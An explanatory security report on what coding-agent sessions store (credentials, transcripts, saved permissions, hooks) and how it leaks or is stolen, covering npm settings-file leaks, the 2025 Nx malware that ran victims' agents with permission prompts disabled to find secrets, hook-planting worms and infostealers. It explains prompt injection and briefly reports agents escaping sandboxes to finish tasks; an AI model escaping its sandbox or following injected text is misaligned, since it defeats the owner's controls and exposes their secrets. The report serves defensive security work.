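# Security of the State Held by Autonomous Coding Agent Sessions

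## What a coding agent session holds and how it can go wrong

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read code, edit files and run commands on someone's behalf. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Like a human programmer, an agent needs the project's files, the passwords and keys for the services involved, and a network connection. It also builds up a record of what it has read and done. Anyone who gets hold of all this can read private code, run up charges on the owner's accounts or alter software that other people install.

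Earlier AI programming tools raised these worries much less because they only made suggestions. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) defines six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5, by what the software may do without permission. Up to level 2, the tool proposes code and a person accepts or rejects it. At level 3, the agent runs commands itself, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine. At level 4, a person reviews only the finished outcome, and a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked it. The levels describe how an agent is used, so the same product can be at level 2 for a user who approves every change and at level 4 for another who leaves it to work unattended.

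### Model, harness and session

The language model inside a coding agent produces only text. The agent acts on a computer through the harness, the ordinary software around the model that carries out its requests to read files, run commands and call services. Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The two work in a loop in which the model requests an action, the harness performs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka thinks the harness helps explain why coding agents can seem much more capable than the same models in a plain chat window.

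A session is one continuous run of a coding agent on a task, including everything the agent can read, use or change. Session state is the files, credentials, settings, network access, memory and records that a session holds or leaves behind. A credential is a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it use a service.

A session is continuous only in a loose sense. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user can close a session and resume it later with its history intact, or fork it, which copies the history into a new session. While the session runs, the model works from its context window, the text it can take in at one time. The harness fills that window with the conversation, the files the agent has opened and the output of its commands, and summarizes older material when space runs short. The transcript is the stored record of the user's requests, the model's replies,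 and the commands run with their output.

### One small job

Fixing a failing test and opening a pull request (a proposal that a project accept a set of changes) sounds harmless, and *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) treats it as a typical job. Suppose a developer gives that job to Claude Code on a laptop.

The session holds a lot before the agent does anything. It has a credential for reaching the model, either the developer's login or an API key, which is a string that identifies the account to charge. It has the user's saved settings, which may define hooks, commands the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. It also has the contents of any memory file, which holds notes or instructions for the agent to read at the start of each session. From the notes Claude Code writes for itself, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first.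 The session may also have connections to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

Now the agent runs the test suite to see what fails. The output goes into the context window and the transcript, and also to the company that hosts the model. If a badly written test prints a database password, the password goes to those places too. The agent then finds and reads the relevant source files, and their contents go to the same places. Before the agent edits a file, the harness saves a copy so that the user can undo the change.

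The fix may need a newer version of a package, a bundle of code that other people wrote. Installing it requires network access, and packages can run their own programs during installation. The harness may show a permission prompt, which lets the user approve an action before it runs. A user who tires of these prompts can save a standing permission for that command, and the saved permission also becomes part of the session state.

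When the tests pass, the agent sends its changes to the code-hosting service and opens the pull request. To do this, it needs a repository token, which is a credential for the project's code repository. The new code may then trigger the project's build pipeline (also called CI/CD), the automated service that tests and publishes code when a repository changes. Ghosh observes that the agent's changes can include the files that determine what the pipeline runs next.

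So a small repair required network access, at least two credentials and a way to hand back work. Ghosh argues that none of these can simply be removed, because the job depends on them, and that each can also be used to leak data, steal a key or change a system nobody meant to touch.

### The state, kind by kind

Anthropic publishes a list of what Claude Code writes to a user's disk. The periods for which the company keeps what reaches its own servers come from Anthropic's *Data usage*, and the period for transcripts that an employer collects comes from Anthropic's *API and data retention*. For a session on a laptop with default settings, the inventory looks like this:

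| Kind of state | Where it sits | How long it lasts | Who else can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working files | The project folder, plus a temporary folder for drafts and helper scripts | The project lasts until its owner deletes it; the drafts last as long as the transcript, unless the system clears them sooner | Other programs the user runs; the model provider, for each file the agent reads; everyone with access to the repository, once the agent has sent its changes there |
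| Context and transcript | Context goes to the model provider; the transcript sits on the user's disk as plain text | 30 days on disk. At the provider, 30 days as standard, or five years for personal accounts that allow training on their data | Other programs the user runs; the provider; an employer that collects transcripts, kept six years by default |
| Credentials | The agent's own login sits in the system's encrypted store on a Mac and in a file on Linux and Windows; other keys sit in environment variables and configuration files | Until they expire or someone revokes them | Commands the agent runs; other programs the user runs |
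| Saved permissions and settings | Settings files in the user's home folder and in the project | Until someone edits them | Other programs the user runs; everyone with a copy of the repository, for the settings stored there |
| Network access | The laptop's own connection, minus whatever a sandbox blocks | While the session runs | Each site the agent contacts sees what reaches it |
| Connected tools | A list of MCP servers in the settings, with a token for each one that needs a login | Until the user removes the tool or the token expires | Other programs the user runs; the tool's operator, for each request |
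| Memory | Memory files in the project and home folders, plus the notes the agent saves | Until someone deletes them; the 30-day clean-up passes over saved notes | Other programs the user runs; everyone with a copy of the repository, for files stored there |
| Logs | Debugging files on disk; usage statistics at Anthropic | Varies; a memory dump made for diagnosis stays until someone deletes it | Other programs the user runs; Anthropic, for statistics that leave out code and file paths |

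Network access is the only row that ends with the session. The rest remains, some of it for years, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the share of an agent's context that persists between sessions as growing. An attacker who steals this state next week can therefore obtain data from a task the developer finished today.

The last column also repeats one entry, other programs that the same user runs. On Linux, Anthropic stores the login in a file that only the user's account may open, which keeps out other people with accounts on the machine but not a program that the user has started. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that an inspection of that file on a Linux machine found tokens for several connected tools next to the login, so stealing the file can give an attacker access to more than one service.

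Other makers use similar arrangements. Codex keeps its login in a plain-text file or in the operating system's credential store, and OpenAI's *Authentication* advises users to treat the file "like a password". Codex's command-line program and editor extension share the login. Kimi, a coding agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a folder for logins and connected-tool credentials that only the current user can open, according to its *Data locations*.

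### Three places a session can run

Much of the table changes when the session runs somewhere other than the developer's laptop. On the laptop, the agent runs alongside their personal files, keys and other projects, most of which have nothing to do with the task. But a person is usually nearby and can watch the work and stop it.

In a build pipeline, an event in the repository starts the agent on a runner, a machine that carries out the pipeline's jobs. Nobody is there to complete a browser login, so the operator has to supply a credential in advance. For Claude Code, this can be a long-lived token in an environment variable, a named value that programs on the machine can read. On a laptop, Claude Code prompts the user once before using an API key it finds in the environment, but in unattended mode it always uses the key.

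OpenAI recommends an API key for most pipeline jobs. It also describes an advanced alternative for trusted private runners, in which the operator copies a personal login file onto the runner and keeps the refreshed file for the next job. A runner has fewer stray personal files than a laptop, but its contents may matter more, because pipelines often hold the secrets needed to publish or deploy software, and a stranger's comment or pull request may trigger the agent.

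A session can also run on a provider's servers, where it continues after the user closes their laptop. According to Anthropic, the service copies the repository to a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), sets the network rules, lets the agent work and then sends the finished branch back to GitHub, the code-hosting service.

Each session gets a fresh machine, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. The machine receives a copy of the repository, including its settings, hooks and memory files, but not the user's personal configuration or stored keys. GitHub credentials stay outside the machine, behind a proxy that adds them to requests. By default, sessions can reach package registries and a list of other approved sites, and the service logs the host names they request.

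These gains depend on configuration. Anthropic's cloud environments have no dedicated store for secrets. If someone puts a key in an environment variable, every command in the session and everyone who uses the environment can read it. OpenAI's cloud service makes configured secrets available while a setup script prepares the container, then removes them before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The agent then works offline unless the user turns on internet access. Mistral deletes the whole sandbox when a session ends, according to its *Sandbox environment*.

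Deleting the machine does not delete the conversation, though. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*, archiving a session only takes it off the list, and a user has to delete the session to remove its data. An organisation can also route cloud sessions to its own servers, but it is then responsible for isolation, network rules and repository credentials.

### Why an agent on a laptop has its user's access

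Operating systems mostly assign access rights by user account, so a coding agent runs with the rights of the developer who starts it, as does every command it launches. Anthropic describes what Claude Code can reach through the terminal as "any command you could run". If the cloud provider's command-line program is already logged in, the agent can use the developer's cloud account without anyone granting it access.

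*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists the credentials a coding agent session can typically reach: keys for logging in to other machines, repository tokens, cloud profiles, and tokens for publishing packages. Most are bearer secrets, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them, on any machine. The damage a credential can do depends on its scope, meaning the actions it permits. A token that can only read one repository has a narrow scope. In a 2025 incident that Ganesan summarises, a single token covered every repository the user could reach, so a malicious issue (a bug report or request that anyone could post) in a public repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents.

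Narrow, short-lived credentials exist but are not yet common. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88 per cent needed credentials, 53 per cent relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, and 8.5 per cent used OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens with limited scope and an expiry date.

An agent can be held to less than its user's full access in two general ways. The first is to check actions as they come up, through permission prompts or, in Claude Code's automatic mode, through a second program that reviews most actions and blocks those it judges risky. These checks miss some risky actions, and Anthropic found that users pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

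The other way is to limit what an action can touch once it runs. A sandbox enforces limits on which files and network addresses a program can reach. Egress control, usually enforced by a proxy, restricts where a session may send data. These limits apply to any command run under them, whether or not anyone read it first. Approvals can still undo the protection. Claude Code decides command by command whether to apply its sandbox, and according to Anthropic, a tired user can click to approve a command that then runs outside it.

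Some parts of a session may also be outside the sandbox from the start. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in command sandbox restricts shell commands, while the agent's file tools, hooks and MCP servers run outside it. A sandbox around the whole program covers those too. But if that sandbox allows any outbound traffic, anything the agent can read may be sent out, and the text the agent sends to its model always leaves the sandbox.

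### How an agent differs from its user

Developers already have all this access, and companies have long tolerated that. Ganesan argues that the same access is riskier when an agent has it. An agent reads text written by strangers as part of its work, and that text can steer it. It also starts other programs that its own safeguards do not monitor, and it acts at machine speed without a person checking each step.

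The last two seem to me differences of degree.

Human developers also install packages they have never inspected, and nobody approves their every command. Agents differ more fundamentally from developers in that text they read can steer them. A programmer who finds an instruction in a bug report to publish the company's keys will ignore or report it, whereas an agent may comply. Ganesan adds that because the agent and its user present the same credential, the service that receives it cannot determine afterwards which of them acted.

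### Three routes to harm

Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models, in which an agent reads an outsider's text as material for its task and then follows it as an instruction. It works because the context window holds the user's request, the project's files and tool output as a single sequence of text, with no enforced separation between instructions and data. Jha and colleagues point out that coding work constantly brings in text from outsiders through bug reports, code comments, package descriptions, web pages and README files.

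Injected instructions are hard to filter out because project documentation legitimately contains instructions, such as how to install the software, so a filter cannot reject everything that looks like one. Jha and colleagues therefore classify defences that train the model to ignore injected text, or try to detect it, as probabilistic. Isolating untrusted text from the part of the system that plans actions limits the damage without needing to detect the attack, but researchers have tested this mainly on general office-style tasks rather than on code repositories. Network access increases the risk because it brings in more outside text and provides a way to send stolen data out. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists prompt injection and the theft of code or secrets among the reasons for leaving internet access off by default.

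Other programs on the same machine can copy an agent's stored logins and transcripts without fooling the model. Ganesan gives the example of a compromised package's install script, which runs with the user's rights and can read any file the user can. The agent may even have started the script itself while installing something for its task.

People disagree about how far an agent's maker should guard against this. Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* describes how Anthropic and the security company Silverfort disagreed in 2026 over the login that Claude Code stores on a Mac. Silverfort called the storage a design flaw, though not a vulnerability, and noted that Anthropic's desktop app asks the user to authenticate again before releasing the same kind of secret. Anthropic closed the report as informative within 19 minutes. Both sides accept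 that an attacker must already be running code as the user. Silverfort's argument is strongest for malware that runs once and takes what it can, because an extra authentication prompt would get in its way.

Even without an attacker, an agent can make harmful mistakes, such as misreading a situation and deleting the wrong thing, or printing a password into a file that it then publishes. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer errors but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, and that some have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. Ghosh cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot by a path that the network filter did not cover.

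Anthropic also treats careless or malicious direction by the user as a separate category of risk. Whoever causes the damage, how much of it can be undone depends on where it occurs. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it and can restore the file from that copy, but it has no such copy of a remote database and cannot recall a sent message.

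## Transcripts, saved permissions and tokens on the developer's disk

Developers sometimes publish session state without noticing. In April 2026, SecurityBrief's *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* reported that Lakera, an AI security company that is part of Check Point, had found passwords and keys in Claude Code settings files inside public software packages. The developers had approved ordinary commands, and their publishing tool had then bundled the record of those approvals with their code. The leaks did not involve a break-in or misbehavior by the model.

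### How an approval ends up in a package

According to Lakera, when a user chooses to always allow a command, Claude Code writes the exact command into a local settings file in the project folder. If the command contains a credential, such as a key for a web service, Claude Code saves that too.

Few developers ever open Claude Code's settings file. Christian (2026), in *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, describes scrolling through the file while fixing something unrelated and finding 37 credentials in plain text. Christian had expected it to contain general rules, such as permission to run the tests, but it contained every approved command word for word.

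The file leaks through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The npm program builds a package from the project folder. A developer can list files to exclude or include, but npm does not exclude Claude Code's settings folder by default. The folder is hidden because its name starts with a dot, and npm gives no warning when it is present.

Anthropic says that when Claude Code creates the local settings file, it also configures git to ignore that file. A user who creates the file by hand has to add that rule. But the rule does not always keep the file out of a published npm package. An older npm guide, *publishing what you mean to publish*, explains that npm stops using the project's git ignore list as soon as the project has an npm exclusion list, even an empty one. This may explain some of the leaks, though Lakera does not sort them by cause.

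The permission prompt in Anthropic's current documentation differs slightly from the one Lakera describes. For a test command, it offers to save a general pattern that allows any text in the rest of the line, so a key later in the line would not be saved to the file. The saved rule applies to future sessions anywhere in the repository, and earlier entries remain until someone removes them.

### What the counts mean

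Lakera wrote a program that watched npm's public feed of changes, downloaded each new or updated package and looked for the settings file. Of about 46,500 packages, 428 contained it, and 33 files in 30 packages held credentials. The credentials included GitHub tokens, keys to production services, tokens giving full control of a Telegram bot, and an npm username and password saved in one entry. Some were npm publishing tokens, which could let a stranger release software under the owner's name.

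The first rate, 428 in 46,500, or about 0.9 per cent, covers packages published or updated during the scan, whatever tools their authors used. Many of those authors may never have run Claude Code, so the risk for its users is presumably higher, though Lakera's data do not show by how much. The rate also does not represent npm as a whole, which includes many packages older than Claude Code.

The second rate, about one in 13, comes from dividing the 33 files with credentials by the 428 packages that shipped a settings file. Those 33 files came from 30 packages, so the rate per package is 30 in 428, or about one in 14. Both figures cover only files that developers published by accident, and settings files still on laptops may contain credentials more or less often. Of all the packages scanned, about one in 1,550 exposed a credential.

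These figures do not show how many of the keys worked. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) calls the credentials live, but Lakera's own report says only that the files contained credentials, and some of those it lists are test logins for local accounts. Lakera does not report any misuse of the credentials.

### Transcripts and session indexes

A settings file holds only approved commands, but the transcript also holds command output and the contents of files the agent reads, so it can contain secrets that were never part of a command. Anthropic notes that only the operating system's file permissions protect the transcript.

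Transcripts can help an intruder even when they contain no keys. Kramer (2026), in *Blacklight*, surveyed what four agents leave on a computer: Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity command-line program. Kramer works at SpecterOps, a company that simulates attacks to test its clients' defences. Besides login files, the survey covers several kinds of record:

- Transcripts can name internal servers, cloud resources and deployment procedures, and show what the user was trying to do.
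- Session indexes list session names, times and levels of activity, so a reader can tell which transcripts are worth opening.
- Settings show which folders the agent trusts, which commands it may run without asking and how its sandbox works.
- Lists of MCP servers and extensions show which databases, ticketing systems and other services the agent can reach.

Much of this information existed before coding agents, but it was spread across terminal history, the code editor and other programs, whereas an agent's records bring it together. Kramer adds that security teams already watch browser profiles and cloud login files, while agent records get less attention and are often easier to read.

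The survey lists where the records are stored and in what formats. Kramer shows results from a home desktop and a MacBook, which establish that the records exist but not how often other people's records contain secrets.

### Where the logins are

Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) compares how 14 AI tools store credentials on Windows, macOS and Linux. Some use the operating system's credential store, an encrypted database for passwords that macOS calls the Keychain. Others write plain-text files to predictable places. Four of the tools show the range:

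| Tool | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Keychain | Plain-text file under Windows access rules | Plain-text file that only its owner may open |
| GitHub Copilot's command-line program | Keychain | System credential store | System credential store, or a plain-text file if there is none |
| Continue | Plain-text file | Plain-text file | Plain-text file |
| OpenClaw | Plain-text file | Plain-text file | Plain-text file |

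Continue and OpenClaw can instead refer to a key kept elsewhere, but the user has to set this up.

Where a login is stored can vary from one machine to the next, so a user has to check the machine to find out. On a Mac, Claude Code falls back to a plain-text file when the Keychain is unavailable, according to SecretSpec. For Codex, OpenAI documents an automatic mode that uses the system credential store if it can and a file otherwise.

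Some of the weakest spots Netwrix describes come from other software around the tool. WSL, the Windows feature for running Linux programs, by default shows Windows files, including login files, as open to every user. Cline, an extension for the VS Code editor, keeps the settings for its connected tools in plain text. If the user has turned on settings synchronisation, VS Code uploads these settings and any tokens in them to GitHub's cloud.

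A Claude Code login includes an access token, which expires after about an hour, and a refresh token, which can obtain new ones. Netwrix found that the login works when copied to another machine. A thief with the refresh token could therefore keep getting in until the user revokes it, although Anthropic replaces refresh tokens as they are used, which may end that access sooner.

### Transcripts that developers share

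Some developers publish their transcripts deliberately. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from public GitHub repositories whose owners had turned on Entire, an open-source tool that records agent sessions and links them to code changes. The first release, in April 2026, had 6,000 sessions. By September the collection had almost 18,000 from more than 700 repositories, with about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. Researchers can use it to see how people work with agents outside laboratory tests. It over-represents early adopters, and about 16 per cent of the sessions come from Entire's own repository.

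Before releasing their dataset, Baumann and colleagues used Microsoft's Presidio to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers, and TruffleHog to remove credentials. They also left out images that users had attached. Their ethics statement describes this cleaning for user prompts and the agent's replies. It does not mention command output, which is also in the dataset and is an obvious place for a password to appear.

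The cleaning was modelled on that of WildChat, an earlier public collection of ChatGPT conversations. That precedent is not very reassuring, because Ayrey, in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, traced a working key in public datasets to a WildChat conversation where someone had pasted it.

Cleaning a dataset also leaves the original transcripts unchanged in their source repositories. Their protection depends on Entire, which redacts transcripts before writing them and calls this redaction "a safety net rather than a guarantee". Its default checks look for known key formats and random-looking strings, so they can miss a short, simple password. Entire does not scan images, and it skips some fields, such as file paths, to avoid redacting harmless text. By default, it uploads the recorded sessions along with the code but does not remove personal details.

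### Keys in committed code

Leaked keys are easiest to count in public source code. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding them, reports that commits (saved sets of changes to a project) made with Claude Code's help had a secret-leak rate of 3.2 per cent in 2025, against 1.5 per cent for all public commits on GitHub. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the gap on the tool alone, because developers decide what to accept, edit and publish, and can override a warning.

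The comparison also fails to match Claude Code users with other GitHub users by kind of project or size of change. Someone building a new AI service with an agent may have more keys to handle. It is also unclear what the percentages count. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in about 1.94 billion public commits, or 1.5 secrets per hundred commits, the same as the baseline. If the percentages count secrets rather than commits that contain them, a few commits with many keys each could account for much of the difference.

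A detected secret may also no longer work, or may never have worked. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) makes this point about GitGuardian's count for 2025, which it treats as a vendor's measurement and not a census. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in the MCP configuration files it examined and could confirm 2,117 of them, or 8.8 per cent, as valid. Some of the others may still work, since automatic checks cannot test every kind of key.

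In SWE-chat, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts, so many of them were paying attention. But in 41 per cent of sessions the agent wrote nearly all the committed code. Users kept more of the agent's lines in those sessions than when they shared the writing, and Baumann and colleagues cannot tell whether the code was better or users checked it less carefully. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per thousand lines in those commits, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. The scanner result covers flaws in code, not leaked keys, but it is consistent with the idea that some agent-written code gets too little review.

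### What the remedies do

The direct fix for the npm leak is to add Claude Code's settings folder to the package's exclusion list. Lakera recommends this and checking what the next release will contain. npm's guide prefers a list of files to include, which seems more reliable because it keeps out a new tool's hidden folder even if the developer doesn't know the folder exists. Both methods require each developer to act, while safer defaults in npm or Claude Code would also protect people who never read about the problem.

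Deleting transcripts sooner leaves less for a thief to find. A user of Claude Code can shorten the retention period from the default 30 days to one, or stop the harness from writing transcripts at all. Anthropic documents some exceptions. Transcripts of sessions that the user started or last continued in Claude Desktop or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, have no age limit unless someone sets one. A command that purges a project's history leaves behind the session's temporary files and any memory dump, which can contain the full conversation and credentials. These measures don't affect copies held by the model provider.

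Deleting transcripts also removes a record of how work was done, and people who find that record useful will keep it. Willison (2025), a software developer who had 379 megabytes of transcripts, called the automatic deletion "nasty" and published a setting that postpones it for 274 years. For such users, it may be more practical to keep secrets out of the transcripts. Claude Code lets them block the agent from reading credential files, but a command that happens to print a key can still put it in the transcript.

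A login kept in the system credential store, such as the Keychain, is much less likely to end up in a backup, a synchronised folder or a repository than one kept in a plain-text file. The store gives weaker protection against malware running as the user. According to Netwrix, VS Code encrypts its extensions' secrets but keeps the encryption key where any program the user runs can get it. The store also doesn't protect a password that is already in a transcript. If Claude Code needs a key, the user can supply a script that fetches it. Claude Code calls the script again after five minutes by default, so the key can be short-lived.

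GitHub's secret scanner searches code and its history, so it misses credentials in a settings file that git ignores, even though that file can still be published in an npm package. According to TechTalks, scanners also tend to miss these credentials because they are inside commands saved in a tool's own settings. Jha and colleagues point out that an agent can also leak a secret through temporary output that isn't stored in a form a scanner can read.

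Detecting theft is harder still, because copying a file does not change it. Kramer notes that the standard file-event log on macOS records changes but does not confirm reads. On Windows, an administrator has to turn on auditing for the relevant files, and on Linux, logging every read can produce a very large number of entries. Unless an organisation sets up read logging beforehand, it may have no local record that someone copied a transcript or a login.

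### Why deleting the file is not enough

Deleting a file removes one copy of the key but doesn't invalidate the key, so the service that issued it will still accept any other copy. To make those copies useless, the owner has to revoke the key at the service and issue a new one.

Published copies are also hard to remove. Lakera explains that deprecating an npm release neither deletes it nor affects copies on other machines. It therefore advises treating a key as compromised from the moment it is published, even if nobody notices for months.

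Ayrey, who works at the company that makes TruffleHog, found 221,303 working credentials in public datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. About 44 per cent of the credentials appeared in more than one dataset. The key from WildChat had spread to 1,131 datasets. No one could track down every copy, but the owner could disable them all by revoking the key.

Many owners leave exposed keys active for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested keys it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64 per cent still worked. Hugging Face emails people when it finds a working secret in something they have uploaded, but Ayrey says that many of the keys in the scan still worked partly because people had not acted on those emails.

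## The Nx package attack of 2025 and later theft by malware

Slow revocation matters most when attackers are already stealing credentials. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building and testing JavaScript projects. These versions stole credentials from the machines of developers who installed them. Two days later, some of the stolen tokens still worked, and attackers used them to expose thousands of private repositories.

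### From one stolen token to thousands of repositories

The attack began in Nx's build pipeline. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the Nx team, explains that an unsafe check on incoming pull requests let a stranger run commands with the pipeline's permissions. The attacker used this to steal Nx's npm publishing token, then released packages outside the normal release process. The releases lacked provenance, a signed record of where a package was built, so the Nx team could tell that they had not come from its pipeline. But npm lets people install packages without provenance.

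Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, date the first malicious version to 22:32 UTC. Seven more versions of the main package followed within about two hours. npm removed them all at 02:44, about four hours after the first appeared, which agrees with Nx's figure. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, gives just over five hours, which is closer to when the maintainers cut off the compromised account, at 03:52.

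The malware ran as an install script. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, Nx's extension for the VS Code editor had installed the new version for some victims without their choosing it.

On macOS and Linux, the malware collected GitHub and npm tokens, keys for logging in to other machines, environment variables and cryptocurrency wallets. It then used the victim's GitHub login to create a public repository in their account and uploaded the stolen data there. The data was encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who found it could read it. The malware also changed the terminal's start-up files so that opening a new terminal would try to shut down the computer. On Windows, it exited without doing anything.

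GitHub deleted most of the repositories quickly, but GitGuardian (2025) thinks the attacker had probably already copied them. On 28 August, attackers used GitHub tokens from the first phase to rename victims' private repositories and make them public. SecurityWeek's *Over 6,700 Private Repositories Made Public in Nx Supply Chain Attack* reports that the code belonged to hundreds of organisations.

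### The victim's agent as a search tool

The malware also tried to use coding agents already installed on the machine. It looked for Claude Code, Google's Gemini command-line program and Amazon's Q, and started them with their permission prompts switched off. It instructed the agent to list files that might be worth stealing, then read those files itself and added their contents to the upload. Gooding and colleagues call this one of the first documented cases of malware using developers' AI tools in this way. The wording of the instruction changed between versions, which they take as a sign that the attacker was refining it during the attack.

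The malware's ordinary code fetched the most useful credentials, the GitHub and npm tokens, without an agent. An agent could make the search more flexible, because it can pick out files that look interesting without the attacker writing a rule for each kind.

GitGuardian found that the malware had targeted agents on 366 machines and that the agents on 95 of them, or 26 per cent, produced the requested list. It believes many agents refused, and some said they would not help with what looked like credential theft. But on some of the other 271 machines, the agent may have crashed, run out of time or not been logged in. Some of the lists that agents did produce may also have contained no secrets.

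GitGuardian describes the refusals as a possibly unintentional but valuable defence. But they are hard to rely on, because a model that refuses one version of a request may comply with another.

### Why a permission prompt could not stop it

A permission prompt covers only what the model asks the harness to do. An install script runs outside the harness under the user's account, so the operating system lets it read the agent's login file.

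Malware can also start the agent, as it did in the Nx attack, and choose its options. These include an option to skip permission prompts, which exists because some people run agents unattended. The harness cannot reliably determine whether the user or an install script chose that option, since both act under the same account. Malware can also edit the user's saved permissions.

Clearer or more frequent prompts would therefore not have helped. Keeping malware away from an agent's credentials requires a barrier that the user's other programs cannot switch off, such as a separate account or a virtual machine that does not contain the credentials.

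### What the counts measure

GitGuardian recorded 1,346 repositories with the attack's distinctive name, and 1,079 of them contained at least one secret, according to the body of its report. The report's summary, however, says the attack took 2,349 credentials from "1,079 compromised developer systems". GitGuardian also says that a third of the compromised systems had an agent installed. Since 366 is about a third of 1,079, it seems to have treated each repository that contained a secret as one machine.

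That is only an approximation. If the malware ran twice on a machine, it could have created two repositories. If a machine had no usable GitHub login, the malware might have created none, even though it had collected the machine's secrets.

Wiz, a cloud security company, counted the damage in three phases, and SC Media's *Massive toll of Nx npm supply chain attack examined* reports its results. The main figures measure different things:

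| Figure | Counted by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,079 repositories | GitGuardian | Public repositories created by the malware that held at least one secret |
| 2,349 secrets | GitGuardian | Distinct secrets in those repositories, about half of which still worked |
| More than 1,000 accounts | Gooding and colleagues | GitHub accounts in which the malware had created a repository, as of 27 August |
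| More than 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files | Wiz | Data exposed in the first phase |
| 480 accounts and 6,700 repositories | Wiz | Accounts misused in the second phase, and private repositories made public |
| 10,767 repositories | GitGuardian | Private repositories made public in the second phase |
| 82,901 secrets | GitGuardian | Secrets in 2,399 of the repositories exposed in the second phase, of which 11,168 still worked |
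| 500 repositories | Wiz | Private repositories exposed in a third phase, on 31 August, all from one organisation |

SC Media also reports totals of more than 2,000 accounts and 7,200 repositories. The repository total is the sum of Wiz's second and third phases, so it excludes the repositories that the malware created. The account total must come mostly from the first phase, because the second involved only 480 accounts.

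The first-phase counts of secrets are fairly close, but GitGuardian counted about 60 per cent more private repositories exposed in the second phase than Wiz did. Different methods may explain some of the gap. GitGuardian used GitHub's public event log, where a repository would appear twice if its owner made it private and the attackers exposed it again.

The first phase yielded just over 1,100 working credentials, and the repositories opened with some of them contained about ten times as many. The theft continued after npm removed the packages. The last leak GitGuardian recorded in the first phase came more than ten hours later, presumably from a machine that already had a copy.

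### Worms that run again when a session starts

By 2026, some malware was using coding agents to stay on a machine. In August, a worm (malware that copies itself) called ChainDrop spread through npm by stealing npm tokens and publishing infected versions of every package those tokens could change. The infected packages still worked normally. A Russian news item, *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), reported 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages.

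The install count in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) indicates the worm's possible reach but doesn't measure infections. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, detected the worm running in ten environments. It also found 453 public repositories that matched the worm's pattern, spread across five accounts whose owners it considers possible victims.

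According to Unit 42, ChainDrop planted two settings in project folders: a VS Code setting meant to run the malware when a developer opened the folder, and a Claude Code hook meant to run it when a session began. The worm could therefore restart even after the developer deleted the infected package. In the sample that Unit 42 analysed, however, only the VS Code setting worked, because the Claude Code hook did not reach the worm's main program.

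Earlier worms had used the same idea. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes one that searched the developer's disk for other projects with Claude Code or VS Code settings and added its hooks there too. Sonar notes that a session-start hook runs before the user types anything and without a permission prompt. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes another worm, Miasma, which used seven configuration files belonging to coding agents, editors and package managers.

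The harness runs these hooks without any input from the model, so the model has no chance to refuse. The Nx malware, by contrast, needed the model to cooperate, and some models refused.

Unit 42 places ChainDrop in the Shai-Hulud family of npm worms but cannot say who ran it, because the family's source code has been public since May 2026 and anyone could have adapted it. The family was still active in October, when The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reported another infected package.

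### Infostealers that collect agent logins

Infostealers are malware that collects logins and other valuable data from a computer and sends them to a thief. They are a common criminal product, and several now target coding agents. In October 2026, Symantec reported that new versions of an infostealer called Aoki were stealing keys and tokens for Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and other assistants. Earlier versions had targeted browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers (Coker, 2026, *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*).

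A thief can sell a stolen AI key or run up usage on the owner's account. Symantec adds that tokens may give access to repositories, cloud services and build pipelines connected to the account. The company does not know who is behind Aoki but thinks the motive is financial, because the malware also targets cryptocurrency.

The same month, *Warden Stealer* (Krejsa and Rubín, 2026) described another infostealer that seeks agent data. Check Point reported an infostealer called Aokigahara that targets Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot accounts, according to *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s'intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026). Its name and targets are similar to Aoki's, so the two may be the same malware and should not be counted as separate threats without more evidence. Gen, a consumer security company, warns that stolen transcripts can be as valuable as stolen logins.

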